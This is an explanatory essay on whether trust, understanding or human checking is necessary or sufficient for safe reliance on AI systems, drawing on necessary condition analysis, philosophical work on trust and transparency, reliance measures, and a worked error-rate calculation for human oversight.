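# Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Safe Human Reliance on AI Systems

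## What "necessary", "sufficient" and "safe reliance" mean

People act on the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in medicine, lending, sentencing, programming and much ordinary office work. Some of those outputs are wrong, so anyone who uses an AI system, or writes rules for using one, has to decide when acting on its outputs is safe. The answers often require the user to trust the system, understand it, or oversee it. Oversight means that a person checks the system's outputs or actions and has the power to correct or stop them.

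The claim "you can rely on this AI safely only if you understand it" makes understanding a necessary condition. If "understand" means knowing when the system is likely to fail, rather than how it works inside, the claim is that nobody can rely on the system safely without that knowledge, however good the software or careful the user. People who make this claim often have evidence for a weaker one, that users who understand the system make fewer bad decisions with it. Listeners may take away a third claim, that understanding is enough to make a user safe. A hospital can make up for a lack of understanding with better software or a second reader if understanding only helps, but not if it is necessary.

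### Which case refutes which claim

Sort the users of a system by whether they understand it and whether they rely on it safely.

| | No understanding | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe reliance** | Empty if understanding is necessary | May hold cases |
| **No safe reliance** | May hold cases | Empty if understanding is sufficient |

*Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)* (Dul, 2026) uses this layout for both claims. It has a separate term, "contributing cause", for a factor that makes the outcome more common on average but need not leave any cell empty.

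The size of an average effect is a poor guide to whether a condition is necessary. Suppose that 100 nurses use a triage tool and half of them understand it. If 40 of the 50 who understand it rely on it safely, compared with 20 of the 50 who don't, understanding helps a lot (80% against 40%). But it is not necessary, because 20 nurses rely on the tool safely without understanding it, and it is not sufficient, because 10 nurses understand the tool but don't rely on it safely. If the figures were instead 5 of 50 and 0 of 50, the gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to 10, but the data would fit the claim that understanding is necessary, because no nurse would have relied on the tool safely without it.

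A single nurse who relies on a tool safely without knowing when it fails refutes the claim that understanding is necessary for safe reliance. If a nurse knows exactly when the tool fails and still relies on it unsafely, that refutes only the claim that understanding is sufficient. Neither case refutes the claim that understanding helps. Testing that claim requires comparing rates of safe reliance across many users. People who argue for necessity often cite accidents in which the operator did not understand the machine. All three claims are compatible with such accidents, so the accidents are very weak evidence for necessity over the other two.

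Dul allows some exceptions to a necessary condition. A case in the cell that should be empty may come from measurement or sampling error, which a researcher can correct or remove. He also accepts what he calls typicality, where a condition is "almost always" necessary and a few genuine exceptions remain. He doesn't put a number on "a few", but he says that many unexplained exceptions are a reason to reject necessity. This seems fine for describing firms or schools, but it weakens an "only if" claim about safety considerably. A genuine exception there would be a case of safe reliance without the condition, which a designer would want to copy.

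Some conditions are necessary by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Cockneys, traditionally defined as all and only those born within the sound of the Bow Bells, which makes being born there both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. Anyone can make understanding necessary for safe reliance in the same way, by defining safe reliance to require it, but then no experiment can test whether it is necessary.

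Order in time matters too. In logic, "X is necessary for Y" means only that Y never occurs without X. Understanding the tool could therefore be necessary for safe reliance even if it were a result of that reliance, for example if a year of safe use taught every nurse how the tool fails. Dul's method assumes that the condition comes first, as does anyone who recommends a training course before first use.

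### Needed here, needed everywhere, and needed how much

A factor can be necessary in one combination of circumstances that produces an outcome, even though other combinations can produce the same outcome without it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie illustrated this with a house fire. A short circuit alone does not burn a house down, but one next to flammable material may. Without the short circuit, the other circumstances in that combination would not have started a fire, though lightning or arson could also have burned the house down. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

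Understanding could easily be like this. Suppose there are two routes to safe reliance:

(U and T) or (R and B) → safe reliance

U means that the user knows when the system fails, T that there is enough time to check, R that the error rate is very low, and B that a software limit blocks any large harm. An organisation that relies on U and T will truthfully report that it needs users who understand the system. An organisation that relies on R and B is a counterexample to the claim that such understanding is always necessary. Dul warns against mistaking INUS conditions for necessary ones, and his method tests only for conditions that are necessary for the outcome overall.

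Inquiries into single events can lead to a similar mistake. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, Mackie thought that a cause is "necessary in the circumstances" for its effect, meaning that both events occurred and the effect would not have occurred in those circumstances without the cause. An inquiry might establish that a doctor caught a bad output because she knew the system's weak spot, but that would not show that other doctors, with other safeguards, need the same knowledge.

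Claims of necessity also differ in how specific they are. "Users need some understanding" is what Dul calls necessity in kind. Necessity in degree ties a level of the condition to a level of the outcome. Suppose a test scores users from 0 to 100 on how well they predict the system's errors. A claim in degree might be that a user needs at least 40 points to keep 95% of decisions free of harmful error, and at least 70 points to keep 99% free. A user with 30 points and a 97% record would refute this claim, but not the vaguer claim that users need some understanding. A user with 80 points and a 60% record would refute neither, because reaching the required level makes the outcome possible but does not guarantee it. On a scatter plot, these pairs of levels form a boundary called the ceiling line, with an empty corner above it. The distinction matters to rule-makers because an employee who clicks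 "approve" on every screen arguably satisfies a rule that requires some oversight.

### Reliance, trust and being right

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output or letting the system act. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) stress that reliance is observable behaviour. Following Lee and See's earlier work on automation, they define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire.

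Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a person can distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option, or trust an adviser and reject a particular piece of advice. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but bases a sentence on it anyway, for lack of an alternative or to hand off responsibility. These examples are hypothetical but plausible, and one real judge like this would show that reliance does not require trust.

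Whether reliance is appropriate depends on the output as well as on the user.

| | AI output is right | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **User rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

An invented example shows what this table captures and misses. Ana and Ben make the same 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right in 90 of them. Without the AI, each would get 70 of those 90 right and 6 of the other 10, for a total of 76. Ana accepts every AI answer. Ben switches to the AI's answer in 14 of the 20 cases where it differs from his and is right, and in 1 of the 6 where it differs and is wrong.

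| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 90 | 89 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (overreliance) | 10 | 5 |
| Right outputs rejected (underreliance) | 0 | 6 |
| Share of own wrong answers corrected when the AI was right | 20/20 | 14/20 |
| Share of own right answers kept when the AI was wrong | 0/6 | 5/6 |

Ana and Ben score almost the same on appropriate reliance as the simple table defines it, 90 to 89, but Ana has shown no ability to tell a good output from a bad one. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask users to answer before they see the AI's advice, and count only the cases where the two answers differ. The last two rows show their measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. This approach excludes the 74 decisions on which user and AI agreed from the start, including four where both were wrong, which someone interested in harm would want to count.

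*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Ten used the simple right-or-wrong, accept-or-reject view, ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, and two took a "dominance" view, which concerns whether the technology's influence on the user did good or harm. These views have different names for the same behaviour. When Ben starts out wrong, sees a right output and switches to it, his switch counts as appropriate reliance under the simple view, correct AI reliance for Schemmer and colleagues, and "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. Readers therefore need to see the formula behind an overreliance figure to interpret it. The most common measure, used in 16 of the studies, was the accuracy of final decisions, which would rank Ana above Ben.

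Five of the studies used a trust-in-automation scale and four used some other rating of perceived trust, but Raees and Papangelis argue that such scores do not show whether reliance is appropriate. People can put high trust in a system because it agrees with them. The system agreed with Ana 74 times, and her trust score would not show that both were wrong in four of those cases. A trust score describes a person's attitude to a system, while appropriate reliance depends on which outputs that person accepted. Raees and Papangelis classified measures and did not pool correlations between trust and behaviour, so their argument concerns what trust scores can record, and they do not estimate how far the scores mislead. The behavioural studies also have limits, since 20 of the 22 recruited laypeople or crowd workers, seven simulated the AI, and most of the tasks had one right answer, unlike a request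 to a chatbot to draft a letter.

### The objection to judging after the fact

All of these measures grade the user by whether the output turned out to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this mixes up the user's belief about how likely the AI is to be right with the user's decision given that belief. When Ana and the AI disagree, the AI is right 20 times out of 26. If nothing on her screen distinguishes the six cases where it is wrong, accepting every output is the best policy open to her, and it is odd to call the resulting errors overreliance.

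Guo and colleagues also find that the usual definition leads to contradictory conclusions about published results. Teams of people and AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people followed the AI too little. But by the usual count, most of the loss in these experiments comes from people accepting wrong outputs, which suggests that they followed the AI too much.

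Their alternative starts from a rate. The reliance level γ is the probability that the user follows the AI when the two disagree:

γ = Pr(user follows AI | AI and user disagree)

The appropriate level of reliance is the γ of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information as the user and maximises expected payoff. A user over-relies if their γ is higher than this and under-relies if it is lower. Guo and colleagues divide the user's lost payoff into reliance loss, from following the AI at the wrong rate, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases.

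Suppose Ben's screen does show enough information to sort all 26 disagreements correctly. An ideal decision-maker would then reach 96 right answers, against 90 for someone who always follows the AI, so good judgement can add 6 right answers. Ben follows the AI in 15 of the 26 disagreements, where the ideal is 20. An ideal decision-maker limited to following it 15 times would choose 15 cases where the AI is right and reach 91. Ben reaches 89. His reliance loss is therefore (96 − 91)/6, or 0.83, and his discrimination loss is (91 − 89)/6, or 0.33. They add up to more than 1 because he does worse than the AI alone. Most of his loss comes from following the AI too rarely, so he mostly needs to learn that it is better than he thinks.

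Real users may instead need to get better at choosing when to follow the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. These findings depend on how the ideal is estimated. The main analysis calculated it from the data at hand, which overstates what anyone could have achieved when every question is different. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

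The objection seems right about blame and about which remedy to try. But the after-the-fact count is still useful, because harm to a patient matters even when the risk was reasonable.

### Safe reliance, and four outcomes that are not it

Reliance is safe if its rate of harmful error stays at or below a stated limit. If h of a user's n decisions lead to harmful errors, h/n estimates this rate. Someone has to choose the limit, define harm, and decide whether to count errors per decision, per patient or per hour. Until they do, nobody can place a case in the two-by-two table or test the claim "only if you understand it". Schemmer and colleagues come close to this idea when they suggest basing target levels of appropriate reliance on legal, ethical and performance requirements.

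Reliance can be safe without being appropriate, or the reverse. Suppose accepting a wrong output harms someone, rejecting a right one only wastes time, and the limit is 6 harmful errors per 100 decisions. Ben stays within the limit with 5, while Ana exceeds it with 10, even though her accuracy is better. If Ana used an AI that was wrong only once in 10,000 decisions, she would easily meet the limit while still not telling good outputs from bad. A user who handles 99% of outputs appropriately can still far exceed a limit of one harmful error per 10,000 decisions.

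Even careful writers use "necessary" loosely. Schemmer and colleagues call appropriate reliance "a necessary condition for the effective use of AI". They also say that if an AI's errors are random and undetectable, people should always follow the AI when it performs better on average. Following that rule takes no case-by-case judgement. The two statements are consistent only if "effective" means that the person and the AI do better together than either would alone.

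Studies of AI use measure at least five different outcomes, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

| Outcome | What it is | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude of confidence under risk | Questionnaire |
| Intention to use | A stated plan or willingness | Questionnaire |
| Use | Actually turning to the system | Logs or observation |
| Appropriate reliance | Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones | Decisions compared with right answers |
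| Safe reliance | Harmful errors within a stated limit | Counts of harm over many decisions |

People can't rely safely on a system without using it, so any condition necessary for use is also necessary for safe reliance. A condition necessary for intending to use a system may not be, because an employee whose firm builds the system into the workflow may use it without ever having intended to. (An influential 1997 definition by Parasuraman and Riley, which Eckhardt and colleagues quote, limits "use" to voluntary activation or disengagement and so excludes this employee.) For example, even if a survey correctly finds that people need to trust a chatbot before they intend to use it, they may not need to trust it to use it safely. A condition sufficient for use is not necessarily sufficient for safe reliance, because people can use a system in harmful ways.

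## Philosophical arguments about whether trust and understanding are required

Philosophers have long tried to distinguish trust from mere reliance. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey this literature and describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". A patient relies on a doctor's training to produce a correct diagnosis, but a patient who trusts the doctor also expects her to act in the patient's interest. Philosophers disagree about whether this expectation concerns her goodwill, commitment or sense of responsibility. Trust and reliance also differ in how people respond to failure. People feel betrayed when a friend gives away a secret, but they should feel only disappointed when a car won't start.

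### Reliance without trust

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. The paper compares three accounts of what it means for A to trust B to do something.

| What A's trust in B requires | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Can AI meet it, on Ryan's view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is confident that B will do it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
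| A believes that B is competent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A is vulnerable to what B does | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B could betray A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B has a particular motive | No | Goodwill towards A | Commitment to A | No |

AI meets every requirement of the rational account, but Ryan thinks this account describes reliance rather than trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but he could not betray them, because they never trusted him. Ryan also worries that companies will use talk of trustworthy AI to shift responsibility from themselves to their products.

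If Ryan is right, nobody has ever trusted an AI system. The claim "you can rely on AI safely only if you trust it" would then imply that nobody has ever relied on AI safely, and a single safe case would refute it. But this would not refute what people usually mean by the claim. They usually use "trust" for the attitude of confidence that questionnaires measure, which is close to Ryan's rational account. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if trusting AI is a conceptual mistake, people may still treat AI as something they can trust. It cites a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

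The case of the judge who distrusts COMPAS but follows it anyway suggests that reliance does not require confidence, though safe reliance might. Everett and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from a cross-cultural preprint, in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. However, the participants may still have trusted the AI advisers to some degree, and the study did not examine whether following the advice was safe.

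In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou et al. (2021) argue that medicine should build on reliance before trust. Trusting a company means depending on its goodwill, and they think the public has seen little reason to expect goodwill from the technology firms entering healthcare. According to legal scholars they cite, English law seemed to protect these firms while leaving clinicians answerable for defects in the systems they chose. Kerasidou et al. want regulation, contracts and penalties that make it in a firm's interest to behave well. They also doubt that appeals for trust work. England's care.data scheme, which would have reused patients' primary care records for research and other purposes, collapsed after the public raised concerns about privacy and commercial use.

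Regulatory penalties offer a route to safe reliance that does not require the patient to trust the AI. Nor does it require the patient to trust the regulator, because if penalties make a firm fix its product, the product is safer whether or not the patient believes in them. However, patients who do not believe in the penalties may refuse to use the product, so their confidence may be a condition of use.

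Other philosophers deny that trust requires a motive in the trusted party. In *Trust does not need to be human*, Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) reply to a critic of trust in medical AI by objecting to the assumption that trust is always between humans. Durán and Pozzi illustrate the alternative with a physician who uses a system for treatment recommendations. At first she checks its performance to judge its accuracy. After enough good results, she stops looking for further evidence and uses the system without monitoring it, which Ferrario and his co-authors call simple trust. In *How much do you trust me?*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023) develop the idea into a mathematical theory that relates levels of trust to the costs of monitoring. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, describe the bottom of this scale, where someone uses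 a system with little or no trust in it, as "reliance without trust".

Durán and Pozzi doubt that the absence of monitoring separates trust from reliance, since people can rely on something without constantly checking it. But if trust does mean relying without monitoring, then it is necessary for unmonitored reliance only by definition, and a rule that requires both full trust and constant human checking is contradictory.

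### Trusting the untrustworthy

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever they trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Ryan quotes, says that being trustworthy helps in gaining trust but "is neither necessary nor sufficient". Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they didn't know this. Prejudice about race or sex can also lead a listener to doubt a reliable speaker.

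Everett and colleagues note that engineers may be able to build a safe and reliable AI system but cannot program people to trust it, because people form impressions from limited cues that may have little to do with how well the system works.

Trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for safe reliance. Suppose a hospital's limit is one harmful error per 100 decisions. Relying on a tool that causes five per 100 is unsafe even if every nurse trusts it, while relying on one that causes one per 1,000 is safe even if no nurse trusts it and they follow it only because hospital policy requires them to. Nurses who distrust a tool can do harm by overriding its correct outputs, but a rule or an automatic process can prevent this without changing anyone's attitude.

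### When explanation runs out

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, defend a version of the claim that people need trust. They argue that explanation can fail even when both parties are honest and motivated, communicate perfectly, and have knowledge in common, and that people must then rely on trust.

Their model treats a person's knowledge as a network of concepts. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find a concept that the listener already has and connect it to the new one. The explainer's network contains N_R concepts, including the one that needs explaining, and the listener shares N_K of them. Neither party knows which ones. The explainer tries concepts one at a time until one works. Truong and colleagues make the search as easy as they can by assuming that every concept in the explainer's network links directly to every other. The expected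 number of tries is then

E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)

The explainer needs about 27 tries on average if the listener shares 10 of 300 concepts, and 150 if the listener shares only one.

Each try takes time, and success brings a fixed benefit B. The expected benefit of try number t is

E(B_t) = B × μ_t / (N_R − t)

Here μ_t is the number of shared concepts the parties still expect to exist after the earlier failures. Each failure improves the odds of the next try by leaving fewer concepts to search, but it also reduces them because it is evidence that the parties share less than they thought. If every number of shared concepts, from none to all, is equally likely at the start, the second effect is larger, and the chance of success falls from 1/2 on the first try to 1/3 on the second and 1/4 on the third.

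Suppose that an explanation would be worth 60 minutes to a doctor and that each try takes nine. Her fifth try has an expected value of 60/6, or 10 minutes, so it is worth making. The sixth is worth 60/7, or about 8.6 minutes, so she stops. If 10 of the 299 available concepts would have worked, she has an 84% chance of giving up without reaching any of them. Parties who start out confident that they share a lot will persist for longer, but even for them the expected benefit eventually falls. Real knowledge is also more sparsely connected than the model assumes, which makes the search harder.

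When no further explanation is available, a user can either reject the system's output or accept it because they trust the system's competence. Truong and colleagues conclude that trust may be "permanently necessary" for using complex AI.

The model gives decent support to the claim that explanation will sometimes fail. Trust enters only at the last step of the argument, which is informal. Here it means confidence in competence, like the confidence people have in calculators because of their track record, and Truong and colleagues recommend that AI systems earn it in the same way. Ryan would call this reliance, and the argument gives no reason to think that users must also believe in an AI's goodwill.

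The choice between rejecting the output and trusting the system also leaves out some options. A programmer can test code that she can't follow, and so accept it without an explanation and without much confidence in the program that wrote it. The judge with COMPAS accepts an output that he neither understands nor trusts. The argument therefore supports only a narrower claim about use, that people who freely choose to act on an output they can neither follow nor check will probably need some confidence in the system. Truong and colleagues themselves warn that plausible but spurious explanations from large language models can lead people to trust the models when they shouldn't, so the confidence that allows people to use a system may also make their use of it unsafe.

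### Knowing how it works and knowing when it fails

Understanding a system can mean knowing how it gets from an input to an output, or knowing when it is likely to fail. Much of the philosophical work on transparency concerns the first kind of understanding. Durán and Pozzi describe three forms of transparency, drawn from the philosopher Kathleen Creel: knowing how the algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, and what happened on a particular run.

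One of their examples shows how much the two kinds of understanding can differ. A program classified a 23-year-old man, "Mr X", as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains. A report on how much each input influenced the result pointed to his marital status, relationship and education, not his ethnicity or country of origin. This is knowledge of the mechanism and would interest anyone worried about discrimination, but it doesn't settle whether the classification was right. A better reason to doubt it is that only 2.1% of people with capital gains above $10,000 are reported as having low incomes, which a person could know without knowing anything about the program.

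Explanations of the mechanism also face what Durán and Pozzi call transparency regress. Researchers often explain an opaque system with a second, simpler model, which may itself be biased or wrong. A third model used to check the second could have the same faults. If safe reliance on any model required an explanation from another model, people could never safely rely on one. At some point they have to accept a model because it has proved reliable, or inspect one directly, which becomes less practical as the chain gets longer.

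### The case that reliability is enough

Several philosophers conclude that people may use an opaque system, even for serious decisions, if it has proved reliable. Buijsman (2026) sets out their arguments in *Accuracy is not all you need!* and then criticises them.

Alex London sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard than medical treatments, which doctors have often used when nobody knew why they worked. He also argues that where doctors know little about the causes of a disease, insisting on an explainable but less accurate system can harm patients through missed diagnoses or unnecessary tests. The argument about harm applies only where the explainable system is less accurate, and Buijsman notes that studies have not found a clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy.

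Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma give the example of an AI system that recommends a dose of chemotherapy. They hold that the system's reliability justifies a doctor in trusting that the dose is right, even if nobody can say how the system arrived at it. They call this view computational reliabilism. Reliability in their sense requires more than accuracy on a test set. The evidence for it includes how developers built and validated the system, whether it fits established science, and whether its results survive debate among experts. A network that sorts photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals fails this standard, even though its developers reported an accuracy of about 95%, because experts do not regard the shape of a face as evidence of criminality.

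Durán and Pozzi illustrate the role of expert debate with baricitinib, a drug that a company's machine-learning system proposed as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the proposal became more cautious about recommending it for them. Nobody had to understand how the system worked internally, but the researchers did contribute knowledge of where its recommendation might do harm. Reliabilists reject the demand to understand the mechanism, but their evidence consists largely of what somebody, not necessarily the user, has found out about when the system can and can't be relied on.

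Maya Krishnan also defends reliability as a source of justification. But justification is neither necessary nor sufficient for safe reliance. A nurse who follows an excellent tool because she likes its logo relies on it safely without being justified. A doctor with good evidence for a tool may be justified in using it on the day an unannounced software update makes it dangerous.

The word "reliable" is also too broad. Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one that gives scientifically valuable outputs "more often than not". They describe a cancer system that does well in general but tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy. The system still counts as reliable, and they ask whether doctors are entitled to keep using it. One error can't settle that question, but if the limit is one missed cancer per 1,000 patients, a system that misses 10 per 1,000 is unsafe even if it is right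 about the other 990. Reliability in this sense is therefore not sufficient for safe reliance. An error rate below the limit would be sufficient, provided that the rate holds wherever people use the system.

### Failures outside the test

The best safety argument for understanding rests on that proviso. Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. Buijsman uses the case to show that developers usually discover such mistakes by observing them, because they don't understand opaque systems well enough to predict the mistakes.

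In an invented medical example, a system that reads scans makes harmful errors in 0.5% of scans from fixed machines and 10% of scans from portable ones. Its developers test it on a sample in which 1% of the scans are portable and find an error rate of about 0.6%, below the limit of 1%. The system is then used in an intensive care ward where half the scans are portable, and its error rate rises to 5.25%. A nurse who knows that the system does badly on portable scans can send those to a radiologist and rely on it for the rest, without knowing why it does badly on them. If the software refuses portable scans, she can rely on it without knowing about this weakness.

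This argument gives more support to the claim that someone must know when the system fails than to the claim that someone must understand its mechanism. Understanding the mechanism matters most for failures that nobody has seen yet. An engineer who could see that the software checks only for round yellow lights might have predicted the trouble with the moon. But there are other ways to deal with unseen failures, such as using the system only in conditions that somebody has tested. The argument shows that understanding the mechanism would help, perhaps a lot, but not that it is necessary.

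Buijsman mainly objects that the accuracy of a system is not the accuracy of the decisions people make with it, since they may ignore good outputs or accept bad ones. He thinks that good explanations would make outputs easier to check. He admits that most experiments with current explanation methods found little or no benefit, and suggests that those methods fail to give users real understanding. This may be true, but then the experiments provide little evidence for his view. He also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, there is no outcome-based case for replacing it with a less accurate but explainable process, and so he gives up the claim that explanation is necessary for safety.

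### Reasons owed to the person affected

That concession does less to weaken arguments about contesting a decision. Someone refused a loan might object that the lender had the wrong income figure or didn't know about a second job. To make these objections, the applicant needs to know what data the lender used, but not how the system works. But an applicant who accepts the facts and disputes the reasoning has to know what the reasoning was. One proposed solution would let the applicant suggest a different rule and test it against the one the lender's system uses. Buijsman replies that with an opaque system nobody knows exactly where the current rule draws the line, so it is hard to say what the alternative changes.

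This argument is mainly about justifying a decision to the person it affects, which does require something like the mechanism, namely the reason for this particular output. It bears on safety only indirectly, because successful challenges expose errors that developers can then fix. But a pattern of overturned decisions can expose a fault even when nobody knows its cause, and Buijsman allows that the hope of targeted repairs may be partly "wishful thinking", since developers can do little to change a system's behaviour except retrain it.

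Whether fairness requires understanding a system also depends on what fairness means. Krishnan argues that people can detect discrimination by comparing a system's outcomes across groups, and can correct it without explaining the system. If fairness means that no group suffers more than its share of bad decisions, she seems to be right, and the checker needs to know how the system fails for each group.

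Other philosophers appeal to a different kind of fairness. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to the information they need to speak up for themselves, both to plan ahead and to get mistakes corrected. Bram Vaassen connects explanation with the ability to shape one's own life, and Seth Lazar connects it with the legitimacy of power in a democracy. On these views, how a decision is made matters even if the outcome would have been the same. A lender with a very low error rate would still wrong an applicant if it could not give a reason for its decision. A record of safe use cannot refute these views, because they are not claims about safety. Publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases would let people challenge the system as a whole, but Buijsman thinks it would do little to help someone challenge a single decision.

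Even here, people are owed an explanation of the decision rather than of the system, and Buijsman argues that an organisation can provide one while using a system that nobody can explain. One sepsis system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, but the doctor diagnoses the patient from test results that she understands. A health insurer lets an AI approve claims that score highly enough and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI assistance. Anyone whose claim is refused can therefore ask a person for the reasons, and claimants who are paid have nothing to contest.

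Buijsman's third example fits less well. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system examined the scans independently, and a flag from either sent the woman for further tests. This saved work and found more cancers. The AI alone can trigger a recall, though not a diagnosis, and Buijsman acknowledges that a false alarm can do harm. If a woman asks why the AI flagged her scan, the clinic can tell her how often such flags turn out to be cancer, but perhaps not which features of the scan led to the flag.

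## When human checking is required: a calculation

If an AI system's error rate is below the limit, people can rely on it safely without checking its outputs. If the rate is above the limit, a checker may lower it by catching wrong outputs, but can also raise it by rejecting correct ones. It takes some arithmetic to see which effect is larger.

### The formula

Suppose an AI assigns each patient to one of several clinics and a nurse checks every assignment. The AI is right with probability p. The nurse accepts right assignments at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. When she rejects an assignment, she chooses a clinic herself and is right with probability h.

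The final decision can be wrong in three ways:

- She rejects a right output and replaces it with a wrong one: p(1 − a)(1 − h).
- She accepts a wrong output: (1 − p)b.
- She rejects a wrong output but replaces it with another wrong one: (1 − p)(1 − b)(1 − h).

Adding these up gives

error = p(1 − a)(1 − h) + (1 − p)[b + (1 − b)(1 − h)]

If she accepts everything without looking, a and b are both 1 and the error is 1 − p. Compared with that, checking lowers the error rate by

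(1 − p)(1 − b)h − p(1 − a)(1 − h)

The net benefit of checking is the share of decisions in which the human checker corrects a wrong output, minus the share in which she makes a right one wrong. If the difference is negative, checking does net harm.

The formula treats every wrong decision as equally harmful and assumes that the four rates are the same for every patient. Its most doubtful assumption is that h does not depend on whether the AI was right. Symptoms that mislead the AI may well mislead the nurse too.

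### Four cases

Take a limit of 5%.

| p | a | b | h | Error | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1 | 1 | any | 4% | Not required |
| 0.80 | 1 | at most 0.17 | 0.9 | at most 5% | Required, and good enough |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 6% | Required, but never good enough |
| 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 8.4% | Not required, and harmful |

When the AI is right 96% of the time, blind acceptance already meets the limit.

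When the system is right 80% of the time and the nurse's own choices are right 90% of the time, neither meets the 5% error limit alone. On the generous assumption that she never rejects a right output, the error rate is 0.2 × [b + 0.1(1 − b)], or 0.02 + 0.18b, where b is the fraction of wrong outputs she accepts. To keep this at or below 5%, b can be at most one sixth, so she has to catch at least 83% of the wrong outputs. That rises to 86% if she rejects one right output in 20, and to 92% if she rejects one in five.

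If the nurse's own choices are right only 70% of the time, she will exceed the limit even if she catches every wrong output and accepts every right one, because 30% of her replacements will be wrong. That leaves an error rate of 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. More careful checking can't lower this rate, so the hospital needs a better AI, a better-trained nurse or a looser limit.

In the last row, the AI would have met the limit without her. It gets 40 of 1,000 decisions wrong. She catches 20 of these errors and corrects 14. She also rejects 192 correct outputs and makes the wrong decision for about 58 of those patients, so errors rise from 40 to about 84. With the same skill at catching errors, she could reject only about 5% of correct outputs before her checking did more harm than good.

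For a nurse who accepts every right output, the share of wrong outputs she must catch to meet a limit L is

1 − b ≥ [1 − L/(1 − p)] / h

So the required catch rate depends on the ratio of the limit to the AI's error rate. The checker must catch 83% of errors whether the AI is wrong 20% of the time and the limit is 5%, or the AI is wrong 4% of the time and the limit is 1%. Better AI does not make the checker's job easier if people tighten the limit to match, and staying alert for 4 errors in 100 is probably harder than staying alert for 20.

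The answer can change if h is not the same for all patients. Suppose the nurse is right 90% of the time overall, but 95% of the time on patients the AI gets right and 70% on patients it gets wrong. A hospital that tested her on ordinary patients would record h = 0.9 and conclude that catching 83% of wrong outputs is enough. But no amount of checking would be enough, because she would get 30% of the AI's mistakes wrong even if every one were caught, leaving an error rate of 6%. A hospital that wants to know whether its checkers make a system safe has to test them on the cases the AI gets wrong.

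Whether oversight is necessary therefore depends on the accuracy of the AI, the skill of the checker and the limit. This is Mackie's INUS pattern again. Finding out whether any system in use meets its limit without a checker requires records of deployed systems, not algebra.

### What the rate of acceptance can reveal

A hospital may not know a and b, but it can usually see from its logs how often staff follow the AI. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what this figure implies about accuracy. They consider yes-or-no decisions, where anyone who rejects a wrong output is automatically right and anyone who rejects a right output is automatically wrong. In the terms used above, h is 1 when the AI is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the formula shrinks to

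error = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

This makes catching errors more valuable and needless rejections more harmful. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the nurse now needs to catch 75% of wrong outputs instead of 83%. But the nurse who raised the error rate from 4% to 8.4% would now raise it to 21.2%.

Let A be the share of all outputs that a person follows. Each value of A allows a range of final accuracy. If an AI is right in 7 decisions out of 10 and someone follows it in 7, they could end up with anything from 4 right answers to 10, depending on which outputs they follow. So A is a poor measure of how well someone is checking. It does set limits, though. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a person can do better than the AI only if

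A > 2p − 1

Only a share 1 − p of the outputs is wrong, so anyone who rejects more than twice that share must reject more right outputs than wrong ones, and loses more than they gain. If the AI is right 96% of the time, a person has to follow it more than 92% of the time to have any chance of beating it. The harmful nurse follows it 78.8% of the time, so in a yes-or-no task she could not beat it whichever outputs she chose to reject.

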